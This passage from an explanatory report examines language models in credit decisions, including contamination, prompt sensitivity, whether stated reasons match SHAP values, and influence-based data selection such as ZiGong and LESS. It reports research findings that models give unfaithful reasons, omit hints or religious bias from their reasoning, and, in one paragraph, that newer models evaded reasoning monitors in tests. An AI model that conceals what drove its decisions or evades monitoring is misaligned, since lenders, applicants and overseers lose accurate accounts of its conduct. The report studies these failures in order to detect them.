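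Earlier research suggests that borrowers' loan descriptions help predict default. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) reviews several studies of these descriptions. In one, Kriebel and Stitz (2022) used BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that process text but aren't designed to write it, and found that even short descriptions considerably improved predictions. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) describes a 2016 study that used spelling errors, text length and emotional words as possible signs of risk. Borrowers can now ask a chatbot to polish their descriptions, which may remove some of these signs.

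Visa's experiment gives more recent evidence that words matter. Dou and colleagues' model did substantially worse when they replaced each merchant's name with an arbitrary code. On merchants absent from the training data, their model kept 81.5% of its usual catch rate, while the production model kept 68.0%. Unlike a new code number, a name such as "Riverside Dental" suggests what a business does even if the model has never encountered it.

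None of this shows how well a 2026 model would predict default from a full loan file that includes letters, accounts and a banker's notes. A direct test would give the same model the table alone, then the table with the documents, and compare both results with LightGBM's.

### Old data and random splits

Public datasets may be in a language model's training text, sometimes with the outcomes. Researchers call this contamination. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on tables they had seen in training than on tables released later, though they still did reasonably well on the later ones. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models for tables and found that none had checked for contamination. It classes German Credit as a high-risk dataset.

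Contamination does not always raise scores. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) found no clear link between possible contamination and the performance of its model, TABULA-8B. But its check probably flagged many clean datasets, because it counted generic column names such as "Date" as matches.

Contamination would inflate the results of models without fine-tuning, so it can't explain why they did worse than the tree-based models on LendingClub loans and credit card customers. It is a bigger concern when a language model does well on German Credit. Contamination is less likely to affect the Chilean and Visa results because neither dataset is public.

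Another problem is that AlMarri et al. split loans from 2007 to 2016 at random, so LightGBM could learn from loans made in 2015 and then predict the outcomes of loans made in 2009. A real lender can learn only from past loans, and the economy may change before the new ones fall due. The language models in that study did not train on the loans, so the random split could help only LightGBM. Splitting by date might have narrowed its lead over them.

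In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, XGBoost was trained only on loans from 2013 and still beat GPT-3.5 on loans from 2014 to 2017. The comparison has a flaw, because GPT-3.5 had to predict "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off" instead of giving a probability, so it could not rank the borrowers within each group.

Shamsi and colleagues included a test set from after the training period, and Dou and colleagues tested their model on eight later periods without updating it. The latter model's performance rose and fell much as the production model's did. Visa does not disclose how long the periods were, so it is unclear how well either model would perform in a recession.

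### Same borrower, different wording

Unlike LightGBM, a language model may give the same borrower a different score when the data is worded differently. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. It presented the same data in several formats, from a list such as "age: 32, loan duration: 48 months" to an ordinary sentence about a 32-year-old applicant.

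With the standard list format, no language model beat logistic regression. Some combinations of model and format did slightly better than logistic regression, but no format was best everywhere, and natural sentences did not reliably help. The test sets had only about 120 to 290 applicants each, and there were many combinations, so a few could have beaten logistic regression by chance.

The wording of the prompt also affects the predictions. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 predicted that 1.7% of loans would default when told to act as the borrower, and 36.1% when told to act as a credit expert with the same loan data. The true figure was 12.3%. A lender that relied on the borrower prompt would approve almost everyone, while one that relied on the expert prompt would reject many people who would have repaid.

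In the Chilean study, the number of borrowers in a prompt also affected the result. GPT-4o's ROC-AUC was 0.702 when it assessed one borrower at a time and 0.753 when it assessed 20 together. The larger batch was cheaper and more accurate on average, but an applicant's score might depend on who else is in the batch. A lender could check this by scoring the same applicant in several batches.

*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), a study of fraud detection, found that asking for a risk score from 1 to 5 worked better than asking for a yes or no on most datasets and models. Fine-tuning was less dependable. The fine-tuned models raised fewer false alarms but often missed more fraud than a system that added retrieved information to the prompt.

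Large amounts of training data can make the prompt's wording less important. With a million training examples, Dou and colleagues' model caught 35.9% of positive transactions when the prompt explained each column and 31.9% when it listed only the values. With many more examples, the prompt without column names did slightly better than one with short names. The columns always came in the same order, so the model could learn what each position meant.

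### What a poor score says about hallucination

Because a wrong forecast is not a hallucination, Qwen-2.5-7B's ROC-AUC of 0.61 doesn't show that it stated anything false about the borrowers.

A language model that predicts default well can still give false reasons for its predictions. Beas and Díaz asked their fine-tuned GPT-3.5, one of their best language models, to explain its predictions. In one case, it predicted default with a probability of 100%, and the first reason it gave was that the borrower had been more than 90 days late. The variable it cited was 0, which meant the borrower had never been that late. Its other reasons, a record of shorter delays and the lack of a mortgage guarantee, were correct. The prediction could have been right, but a lender that copied the first reason into a refusal letter would have given the applicant false information.

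Miss is also a poor measure of hallucination, because it counts a garbled answer and a sensible refusal as the same failure. A misread figure can cause both a false statement and a bad forecast, so a lender could have the model list the figures it used for each prediction, then check them against the file.

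## Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its score?

Suppose a lender writes to an applicant, "We refused your loan because your debts are too high for your income." The lender can check the debts against the file, but the letter also implies that they lowered the model's score. That can be false even if the debts are high. Perhaps the low score was due to two late payments, and the model would have given the same score to someone with few debts. The stated reason is then a hallucination, and the applicant may spend a year paying down debt and be refused again.

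Accuracy tests can't detect when a model's stated reasons differ from what drove its score. Two models whose scores match for every borrower have the same ROC-AUC, even if one gives true reasons and the other gives made-up ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that is consistent with the model's decision process.

Some false reasons are obvious from the file alone, such as the 90-day delay that Beas and Díaz's model invented. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found many errors of this kind. They gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. The models had to approve or refuse each one and pick reasons from nine standard codes. The prompt contained nothing about credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model fine-tuned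 for finance, cited it in 52.6% of its refusals of applications from majority-Black areas of Georgia. When the researchers swapped in the details of a majority-white area and kept the applicants' finances the same, the figure was 45.9%.

A model can also give different reasons for the same decision. Mistral-7B refused applications at nearly the same rate whichever neighborhood the researchers gave. But among applications from Hispanic areas of New York that it refused with both the original neighborhood and a majority-white one, it chose the reason code "other" for 51.3% with the original and 7.7% with the majority-white one. None of the nine codes covers neighborhood, so a model could report neighborhood's influence only by choosing "other".

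On average, a model and the original lender shared only 21% to 40% of the reason codes that either gave. But the lenders could see credit scores and other details that the models lacked, and a model's reason can differ from a lender's and still be the true reason for the model's decision. To check that, researchers need a way to measure what drove the decision.

### How SHAP divides a score

The usual measure of what drove a score is SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its input features. It starts with the model's average prediction for a set of comparison borrowers, called the background data, then adds the applicant's features one at a time.

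Suppose a model predicts a default risk that averages 10% for the background borrowers and is 40% for an applicant with a low income, a high debt-to-income ratio and two late payments. The software calculates the prediction for only some of the applicant's features by filling in the rest with values from the background borrowers and averaging the model's predictions.

| Features taken from the applicant | Predicted risk |
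|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income | 14% |
| Debt ratio | 16% |
| Late payments | 20% |
| Income and debt ratio | 26% |
| Income and late payments | 24% |
| Debt ratio and late payments | 30% |
| All three | 40% |

A feature's effect depends on when the software adds it. Adding income first raises the risk by 4 points, from 10% to 14%, but adding it after the debt ratio raises it by 10 points, from 16% to 26%. SHAP therefore averages the effect over every possible order.

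| Order | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt ratio, late payments | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Income, late payments, debt ratio | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Debt ratio, income, late payments | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Debt ratio, late payments, income | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Late payments, income, debt ratio | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Late payments, debt ratio, income | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **7** | **11** | **12** |

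The SHAP values always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the starting point:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the prediction for the applicant, φ₀ is the average prediction for the background data, and every other φ is the SHAP value of one feature. In the example, 40 = 10 + 7 + 11 + 12.

The result depends on the background data. If every comparison borrower had the same high debt ratio as the applicant, the starting point would be 16%, and filling in the ratio from the background would not change the prediction. The debt ratio would get a SHAP value of 0, income 10 and late payments 14. The debt ratio would no longer be a reason, even though the applicant, the model and the 40% risk are the same.

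SHAP also describes how a model behaves, not what causes default. In the loan study by AlMarri et al., higher interest rates raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment. A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so this result may arise because the rate overlaps with LendingClub's risk grade. These SHAP values therefore give a lender no reason to expect that raising rates would improve repayment.

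### Stated directions and measured ones

AlMarri et al. also used SHAP to check what language models said about individual features. The 21 features in their data can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways, so they sampled four orders for each of 250 borrowers, which still took about 440 model runs per borrower. They then asked each model whether a given feature would affect a loan application positively, negatively or not at all.

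Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B all gave explanations in which a higher debt-to-income ratio lowers the chance of repayment. This matched the SHAP values for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its predicted chance of repayment. A credit officer would find Gemma's explanation sensible, but it was wrong about how Gemma scored the most indebted borrowers. For LendingClub's sub-grade, a finer version of its risk grade, all three models' explanations matched their SHAP values.

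*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to three tasks: predicting company bankruptcies, loan repayment and the expiry of financial workers' licenses. It classed a feature's measured effect as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise with the feature (a correlation above 0.1), negative if they tended to fall (below −0.1) and neutral otherwise. The table shows how often the models' stated directions matched the measured ones when the prompt also asked for a brief explanation.

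| Model | Average over the three tasks | Loan repayment only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.2% | 8 of 12 features |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.2% | 7 of 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.2% | 7 of 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29.4% | 3 of 12 |

The three tasks have only 47 features in total, and choosing among the three answers at random would match on about 16 of them (33%). Gemma matched on 27, clearly better than guessing, while Qwen matched on 14, about the same as guessing. When the models weren't asked for an explanation, every model's average was lower, and Gemma's was 50.0%.

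AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to the names of the features. A name such as "profit" implies a direction, regardless of how the model uses the number. The wording of the question may also have caused some mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, "positive" meant more likely to go bankrupt, but a model that called profit "positive" may have meant that profit is good for a company. That ambiguity can't explain Qwen's poor result on loans, where "positive" meant repayment.

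A more serious limitation is that both studies asked about features in general, not about one applicant. A model's answer that debt usually makes repayment less likely can be correct even if the model didn't use debt that way in its own predictions. The models were also small and date from 2024. The results are a good reason not to trust an answer just because it sounds sensible, but a lender can't use them to estimate how many reasons in a current model's refusal letters would be false.

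### Wording reasons and inventing them

A lender can instead calculate the reasons with SHAP from a conventional model's score and use the language model only to word them. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* compares this "translator" role with an "autonomous explainer" role, in which the language model has to work out the reasons itself. The researchers tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 LendingClub borrowers, whom they had scored with both logistic regression and XGBoost.

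The language models acting as translators received a list of 24 features ranked by importance and had to return it unchanged. They made one error in 3,000 outputs, when Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "2 Years". In a real letter, that error would wrongly suggest that the applicant had missed payments very recently.

As explainers, the models received the borrower's details and the predicted risk, and had to name the four features that mattered most. The table shows the average share of the four that they got right. Choosing at random would give 16.7%.

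| Model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Two worked examples helped, but GPT-4-turbo still named all four features correctly for only 13 of the 500 borrowers with logistic regression and three with XGBoost. The language models had no access to the workings of either scoring model, so they could only guess which features usually matter in lending. These results may make the guesses look worse than they were, because some features are near-duplicates. A model that named the loan's grade instead of its sub-grade was marked wrong, though an applicant would hardly notice the difference.

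The translator test was much easier than writing a letter because the models only had to copy names, not write prose or say whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. Pratama and Tseng's case of reversed risk factors shows that models can also make mistakes when putting reasons into words. A lender that has calculated the reasons separately can check each letter against its list and correct it, but it has no such list when a language model chooses the reasons itself.

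If the language model also produces the score, the lender can still calculate SHAP values for it. But AlMarri et al.'s study used 440 runs per borrower, and at that rate 1,000 applications would take 440,000 runs.

### Is visible reasoning more faithful?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender might hope to find the true reasons for a score there. Researchers often test whether such reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it.

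In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used 498 multiple-choice questions to test whether 12 open reasoning models acknowledged hints that changed their answers. They did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Earlier research found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate depends partly on how researchers decide whether a model acknowledged a hint. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same cases and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

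A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The 87.5% figure may be too high, because a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered. Still, a lender that copied its refusal reasons from the final answer would probably miss influences that appeared in the reasoning.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When it approved only one applicant in a pair, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and a minor concern for the other.

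Some of these reversals may have been chance, since each model assessed each version only once. In those cases religion didn't affect the decision, so the stated reasons didn't need to mention it. But chance is very unlikely to explain the overall difference across 2,500 applications. Training a model to reason didn't solve the problem on loan approval. Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unmentioned influences in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model without that training.

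Other results are more favorable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that earlier studies found reasoning models more faithful than other models, but far from perfect. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. At other times, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. This suggests that a lender could trust the written steps of a long income calculation more than an essay about why an applicant seems risky.

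Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations are useful even if they are incomplete. If a model says it refused someone because of a high debt ratio, a reader should expect it to treat a similar applicant with a low ratio differently. The researchers had other models predict such answers with and without the explanation, and calculated:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

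If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes 5 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model itself.

Mayne and colleagues used tasks such as predicting income or heart disease from a short profile, which resemble credit decisions but don't include one. About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and more reasoning had limited benefit.

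Newer models may not be easier to check. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade this monitoring, though mostly in tests that instructed them to. A lender shouldn't assume that a more capable model gives more faithful reasons, although neither finding concerns loan decisions.

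### How good a standard is SHAP?

A mismatch with SHAP does not prove that a model's explanation is false, because SHAP values are themselves estimates. AlMarri and colleagues used five typical background rows and four sampled feature orders, and they acknowledge that different background data or more orders might change their values. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) calls SHAP rigorous but slow, and researchers take such shortcuts to save time.

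SHAP can also test a model on loans that could not exist. LendingClub's data list a loan's grade and sub-grade separately, so replacing only one of them with a value from the background data can produce a grade A loan with sub-grade G5. The model's prediction for such a loan may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

SHAP also hides how features work together, because it gives each feature a single number. In the three-feature example, income alone adds 4 points of risk and the debt ratio alone adds 6, but together they add 16. A language model might correctly write that the debt is a problem mainly because the income is low, but no one could confirm or refute this from the SHAP values of 7 and 11. Other standards also have limits, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing tests with a supposedly known right answer remain tied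 to particular tasks.

A lender can also test a stated reason by changing that feature and running the model again. Suppose the lender in the example refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. Replacing the applicant's late payments with values from the background data lowers the risk from 40% to 26%, still a refusal. Doing the same with the debt ratio lowers it to 24%, and the lender approves the loan. SHAP ranks late payments first, but only the debt ratio would have changed the decision on its own. Both results are correct, so the lender has to define "main reason" before checking whether the model's stated reason matches it.

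## Does selecting the training data reduce hallucination and forgetting?

An influence score estimates how much one training example raised or lowered a model's error on another example, much as SHAP estimates how much each feature of an applicant contributed to a score. Before fine-tuning a model, a lender could use influence scores to remove borrower records that would increase its error.

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that also offers loans, used this idea to build a credit language model called ZiGong. Its developers say that selecting the data reduces hallucination and forgetting, but they report no measurement of either. Research outside credit gives more direct evidence that selection can reduce a model's false statements, though part of the benefit may come simply from training on less data.

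### How influence scores work

One way to measure a record's influence is to train the model twice, with and without that record, and compare the results. Doing this for each of 50,000 borrower records would take 50,001 training runs. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows a single run and adds up the effects of the training steps that use each record.

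The effect of one step follows the same formula as forgetting. Written as a fall in error, it is:

fall in test error ≈ η × (g_train · g_test)

As before, η is the learning rate. The two lists, called gradients, now belong to a training example and a test example. If their product is positive, training on the first example lowers the error on the second (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

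Recalculating the gradients for every step of a long training run is impractical. TracInCP, the practical version, uses only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracInCP = Σ ηᵢ × (g_train,ᵢ · g_test,ᵢ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, and both gradients come from the model at checkpoint i. Using only checkpoints saves a lot of computing but loses some accuracy, because the model keeps changing between them.

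Garima and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 small photos. They gave 10% of the photos wrong labels, trained a model, and ranked the photos by how much each one influenced the model's error on that same photo. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two older methods. A lender could search in the same way for borrowers whose records wrongly show a default. Someone would still have to check each case, because an unusual borrower with a correct label can also rank high.

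### How ZiGong selects its data

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZiGong 1.0*, argue that TracInCP was designed mainly for images and ignores the order of a customer's actions. (Garima and colleagues had also applied it to a table of house prices and to encyclopedia text.) Their version, TracSeq, adds a decay factor:

TracSeq = Σ γ^(T − tᵢ) × ηᵢ × (g_train,ᵢ · g_test,ᵢ)

T is the current time, tᵢ is the time of checkpoint i, and γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If γ is 1, the formula is the same as TracInCP. A smaller γ reduces the weight of earlier checkpoints.

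Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints, at times 1, 2 and 3, with a learning rate of 0.1 and T = 3. The table gives the gradient products for two training examples, A and B.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Score with γ = 1 | Score with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Example B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Weight with γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | | |

With γ = 0.5, A's score is 0.1 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 0. A helped early in training and did harm at the end, so the decay removes its advantage. B helped most at the end and keeps most of its score.

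ZiGong's developers use a small credit model to score the training examples, which takes much less computation than calculating gradients for a large one. High-influence examples make up 30% of the final training set, and the other 70% are a random sample of the whole dataset. The developers turn these examples into questions and answers and use them to fine-tune Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, with LoRA.

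Lei and colleagues report that training on half the data, chosen by influence, gave better results than training on all of it, and that KS improved. They also say that DiDi uses the method in Behavior Card, a service that supports its lending. But they don't give enough detail for another team to repeat the work. They don't state the value of γ or identify the small model, and a table of settings has an unfilled placeholder for the number of training steps.

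### What does the decay factor weight?

The exponent in the decay formula contains the time of the checkpoint, not the date of the customer record. The decay therefore doesn't give more weight to recent records, although Lei and colleagues say it does. If the model doesn't receive the dates, two otherwise identical records from 2019 and 2024 have the same gradients at every checkpoint, so they get the same score whatever the value of γ.

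The exponent would have to use each record's date to favor recent records. If A dates from time 1 and B from time 3, a γ of 0.5 would multiply A's original score by 0.25 and leave B's unchanged, giving scores of 0.05 and 0.3. The two kinds of time could be related if DiDi trained the model on its records in date order and saved a checkpoint after each month, but the paper doesn't describe this.

If TracSeq's decay does weight checkpoints, it favors later ones, which other research suggests are less useful. Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints saved after training has settled add little, because the gradients are tiny by then. They recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the error is falling steadily. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives more weight to early checkpoints. Credit data might behave differently, but Lei and colleagues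 don't compare γ = 1 with any smaller value.

The public datasets in ZiGong's main test could not settle the question either. German Credit and the Australian credit dataset have one row per applicant, so neither contains the earlier and later customer behavior that TracSeq is supposed to connect. A proper test needs repeated records of the same customers, such as the transaction histories that Lei and colleagues mention among their inputs.

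### Did ZiGong predict better?

Lei and colleagues tested ZiGong on five of the nine datasets in the CALM benchmark. The table adds two comparisons they left out: the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, and the specialist models that Feng and colleagues listed.

| Dataset | Most common answer | CALM | ZiGong | Specialist model | ZiGong's Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.660 | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.804 | 0 |
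| Australian credit | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.779 | 0.902 | 0.014 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.880 (rebalanced data) | 0.031 |
| ccFraud | 0.941 | 0.514 | 0.987 | 0.826 | 0 |
| Travel insurance claims | 0.985 | 0.929 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.064 |

On the Australian data, ZiGong was far more accurate than CALM and slightly more accurate than GPT-4, which scored 0.748. The dataset's columns are anonymous, so ZiGong probably learned the patterns from the training rows.

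ZiGong's result on ccFraud looks even better, but the figures are inconsistent. About 5.9% of the benchmark's test cases are fraudulent, and ZiGong got only 1.3% of all cases wrong. Even if every error was a missed fraud, it would have caught about 78% of the frauds. Its MCC would be about 0.87 or higher, compared with 0.344 for the specialist model. But so few errors on those cases should give an F1 of at least 0.985, and the paper reports 0.982. Either one of the figures is wrong or ZiGong was tested on different cases.

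The other three results are weak. On German Credit, ZiGong beat CALM by fewer than ten applicants and did worse than a model that labels every applicant "good". On the travel insurance data, it was less accurate than CALM. On Credit Card Fraud, it was slightly less accurate than Llama 2, which caught no fraud. Lei and colleagues don't report MCC, which would have shown whether ZiGong caught any. Feng and colleagues, however, report it for three of these five datasets.

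ZiGong's accuracy of 0.998 on Credit Card Fraud also can't be compared directly with CALM's. ZiGong gave no usable answer in 3.1% of cases, so its accuracy could be at most 0.969 if those cases counted as errors. Lei and colleagues must have treated them differently, but Feng and colleagues appear to count unanswered cases as errors. If the 0.998 covers only the cases ZiGong answered, its accuracy across all cases was about 0.967.

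The comparison table also contains a copying error. It lists a Miss of 0.806 on the Australian data for FinMA, a financial model, but in the original table that figure belongs to another model, ChatGLM2, and FinMA answered every case.

Even the good results don't show that data selection works. CALM started from Llama 2 and ZiGong from Mistral 7B, so the choice of starting model could explain the difference between them. Isolating the effect of selection would have required comparing ZiGong with Mistral 7B fine-tuned on a random set of the same size.

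### Did it reduce hallucination or forgetting?

Lei and colleagues report accuracy, F1, Miss and KS, but not a hallucination rate or results from a general knowledge test before and after fine-tuning. Miss is the closest thing to evidence on forgetting. It was 0 for CALM on all five datasets but higher for ZiGong on three. The paper does not report Mistral's own Miss, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning caused these failures.

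There is also little reason to expect the method to reduce false statements. An influence score measures how much a training record changes the model's error on particular test examples. If those examples are borrowers labeled "good" or "bad", the selected records should help the model predict default, but they may not help it copy an income correctly from a payslip. To reduce false statements, a lender would have to score its training data against examples of correct statements and justified refusals. To prevent forgetting, it would also need examples of skills the model already has, such as calculating a debt-to-income ratio.

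The result with half the data has other weaknesses. Lei and colleagues compared high-influence records with low-influence ones and with the full dataset, but they don't mention testing a random half. They also trained on the selected records alone in that experiment, while ZiGong's final training set was 70% randomly chosen records. Nobody knows whether the other 30% made a difference.

The selection may have used the evaluation data. The formula compares each training record with "test data", and the paper doesn't mention a separate set of examples for choosing records. In research on influence, a "test example" can be any example whose prediction someone wants to explain, so the wording alone doesn't prove a mistake. But if the researchers chose the records that most reduced the error on the evaluation cases, the reported scores would overstate how well the model performs on new cases.

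DiDi's use of the method suggests that the company finds it useful, but Lei and colleagues report no results from the service. All four of ZiGong's developers also worked on *A Unified Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Financial Data via Dual-Granularity Prompting* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that in live use KS rose by 6.3 percentage points and the bad-debt rate fell by 9.9%. Those results are for FinLangNet, a different model that predicts customers' future financial behavior from tables and sequences of events, so they are not evidence that ZiGong makes fewer false statements.

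### A better test of influence scores

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested influence-based selection more carefully. They trained a model with LoRA on a random 5% of about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers, and saved four checkpoints. They then calculated a gradient for every example and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They scored each example by comparing its gradient with those of a few examples of the target task, and trained a model on the highest-scoring 5%.

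LESS changes the influence formula in two ways. It adjusts the gradients for Adam, the training procedure developers normally use for language models, and it divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Without the second change, the method favored examples with short answers, which tend to have larger gradients, and the trained models did markedly worse.

TracSeq has no such correction. ZiGong's training data mix one-word answers such as "good" with longer ones, so scoring them with TracSeq might favor the one-word answers. Training on a narrower set of answers could make forgetting worse. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) also warns that gradients can produce spurious influence scores.

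The table shows Xia and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, the model family that ZiGong uses. They tested it on MMLU, the general knowledge exam; TydiQA, which tests reading in nine languages; and BBH, which tests reasoning.

| Test | All the data | Random 5% | 5% chosen by LESS | 5% chosen using Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
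| BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

The selected 5% beat the full dataset on all three tests. But a random 5% came within a point of the full dataset on two of them and beat it on the third. A result like ZiGong's, in which half the data does better than all of it, is therefore weak evidence that selection helps unless a random half is tested too.

LESS did better than random selection in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It did better than training on the full dataset in five of the nine. In the last column of the table, one model's gradients helped to choose data for another, which supports one part of ZiGong's design. In a separate experiment, even a model with 14 million parameters could be used to choose useful data for much larger ones.

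Xia and colleagues also kept data selection separate from the final test. For MMLU, they used 285 questions to choose the data and 18,721 others to evaluate the models. Calculating the gradients alone took 48 hours on a single high-end chip. The method also scores each example separately, so two copies of a high-scoring record both rank near the top, even though the second adds little. In a loan portfolio with thousands of similar borrowers, most of the top-ranked examples could be near-copies.

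*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found that a simpler method, RDS+, worked better than LESS. RDS+ needs no gradients, because it picks training examples whose internal representations are similar to those of the target examples. The paper compared several methods by training Llama-2-7B on the 10,000 examples each method chose from 200,000. Averaged over seven tests, RDS+ scored 46.4, compared with 44.2 for LESS and 40.9 and 42.2 for two kinds of random selection.

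Several other methods did worse than random selection. One that chose the examples on which the model had the highest error scored only 34.2. LESS scored 19.6 at writing code, while random selection scored 27.0 or more, even though the researchers had used LESS to select data for that task. When they enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples, the score for RDS+ rose to 50.5, but LESS required too much computation to run.

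Neither study measured hallucination in documents like credit memos. But Xia and colleagues found that models trained on data selected by LESS scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, than models trained on randomly selected data or the full dataset. They also suggest that the harm from training on more data may be related to forgetting, but they didn't test this.

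### Choosing facts the model partly knows

Another way to select data is to check what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues, whose experiments linked new facts to hallucination, divided training questions into four groups based on the 170 answers PaLM 2-S gave to each question before fine-tuning. Ten were its most likely answers to different prompts, and the other 160 had some randomness in the choice of words. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The table shows accuracy after 50 passes through the training data.

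| Training questions | Original model's answers | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on test questions it had reliably answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Likeliest answer always right | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | Likeliest answer sometimes right | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some of the random answers | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | Never right | 25.8% | 55.8% |

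Training on the "maybe known" questions gave the best overall result and caused little forgetting. Training on facts the model could already recall reliably preserved those facts, but did less to improve its recall of facts it got right only some of the time.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to two stages. They first trained Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B only on "maybe known" facts. Then they sorted all the facts again, because training had made some weakly known or unknown ones easier to recall. In the second stage, they trained on the facts that were now "maybe known" and added a fifth of the "highly known" facts in each pass to prevent forgetting.

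| Model | Accuracy before training | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 29.93% | 32.98% | 33.80% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 31.55% | 39.16% | 39.59% |

The second stage added less than a point for either model, and more rounds brought no improvement. Li and colleagues also report that the second stage increased the amount of knowledge acquired by 24%. This figure is based on the number of "highly known" facts in the training pool, which rose from 34,426 to 49,959 in the first stage and then to 53,691 in the second. The second gain is 24% of the first, but it raised the total by only 7.5%.

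Selection didn't prevent forgetting in the first stage. Of the 34,426 facts that Qwen2-7B had known well, 3,192 dropped to "weakly known" or "unknown". When the researchers sorted the facts twice with the untrained model to check for chance variation, no fact dropped that far, so training must have caused nearly all the losses. LLaMA3-8B lost only 381 facts this way, about 1% of those it had known well.

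The second stage did much less damage. Only 97 of the 49,959 facts that Qwen2-7B then knew well dropped that far. On separate test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy rose from 85.0% after one stage to 86.9% after two. The model still got about 13% of those questions wrong, so the method recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

### Does selection reduce false statements?

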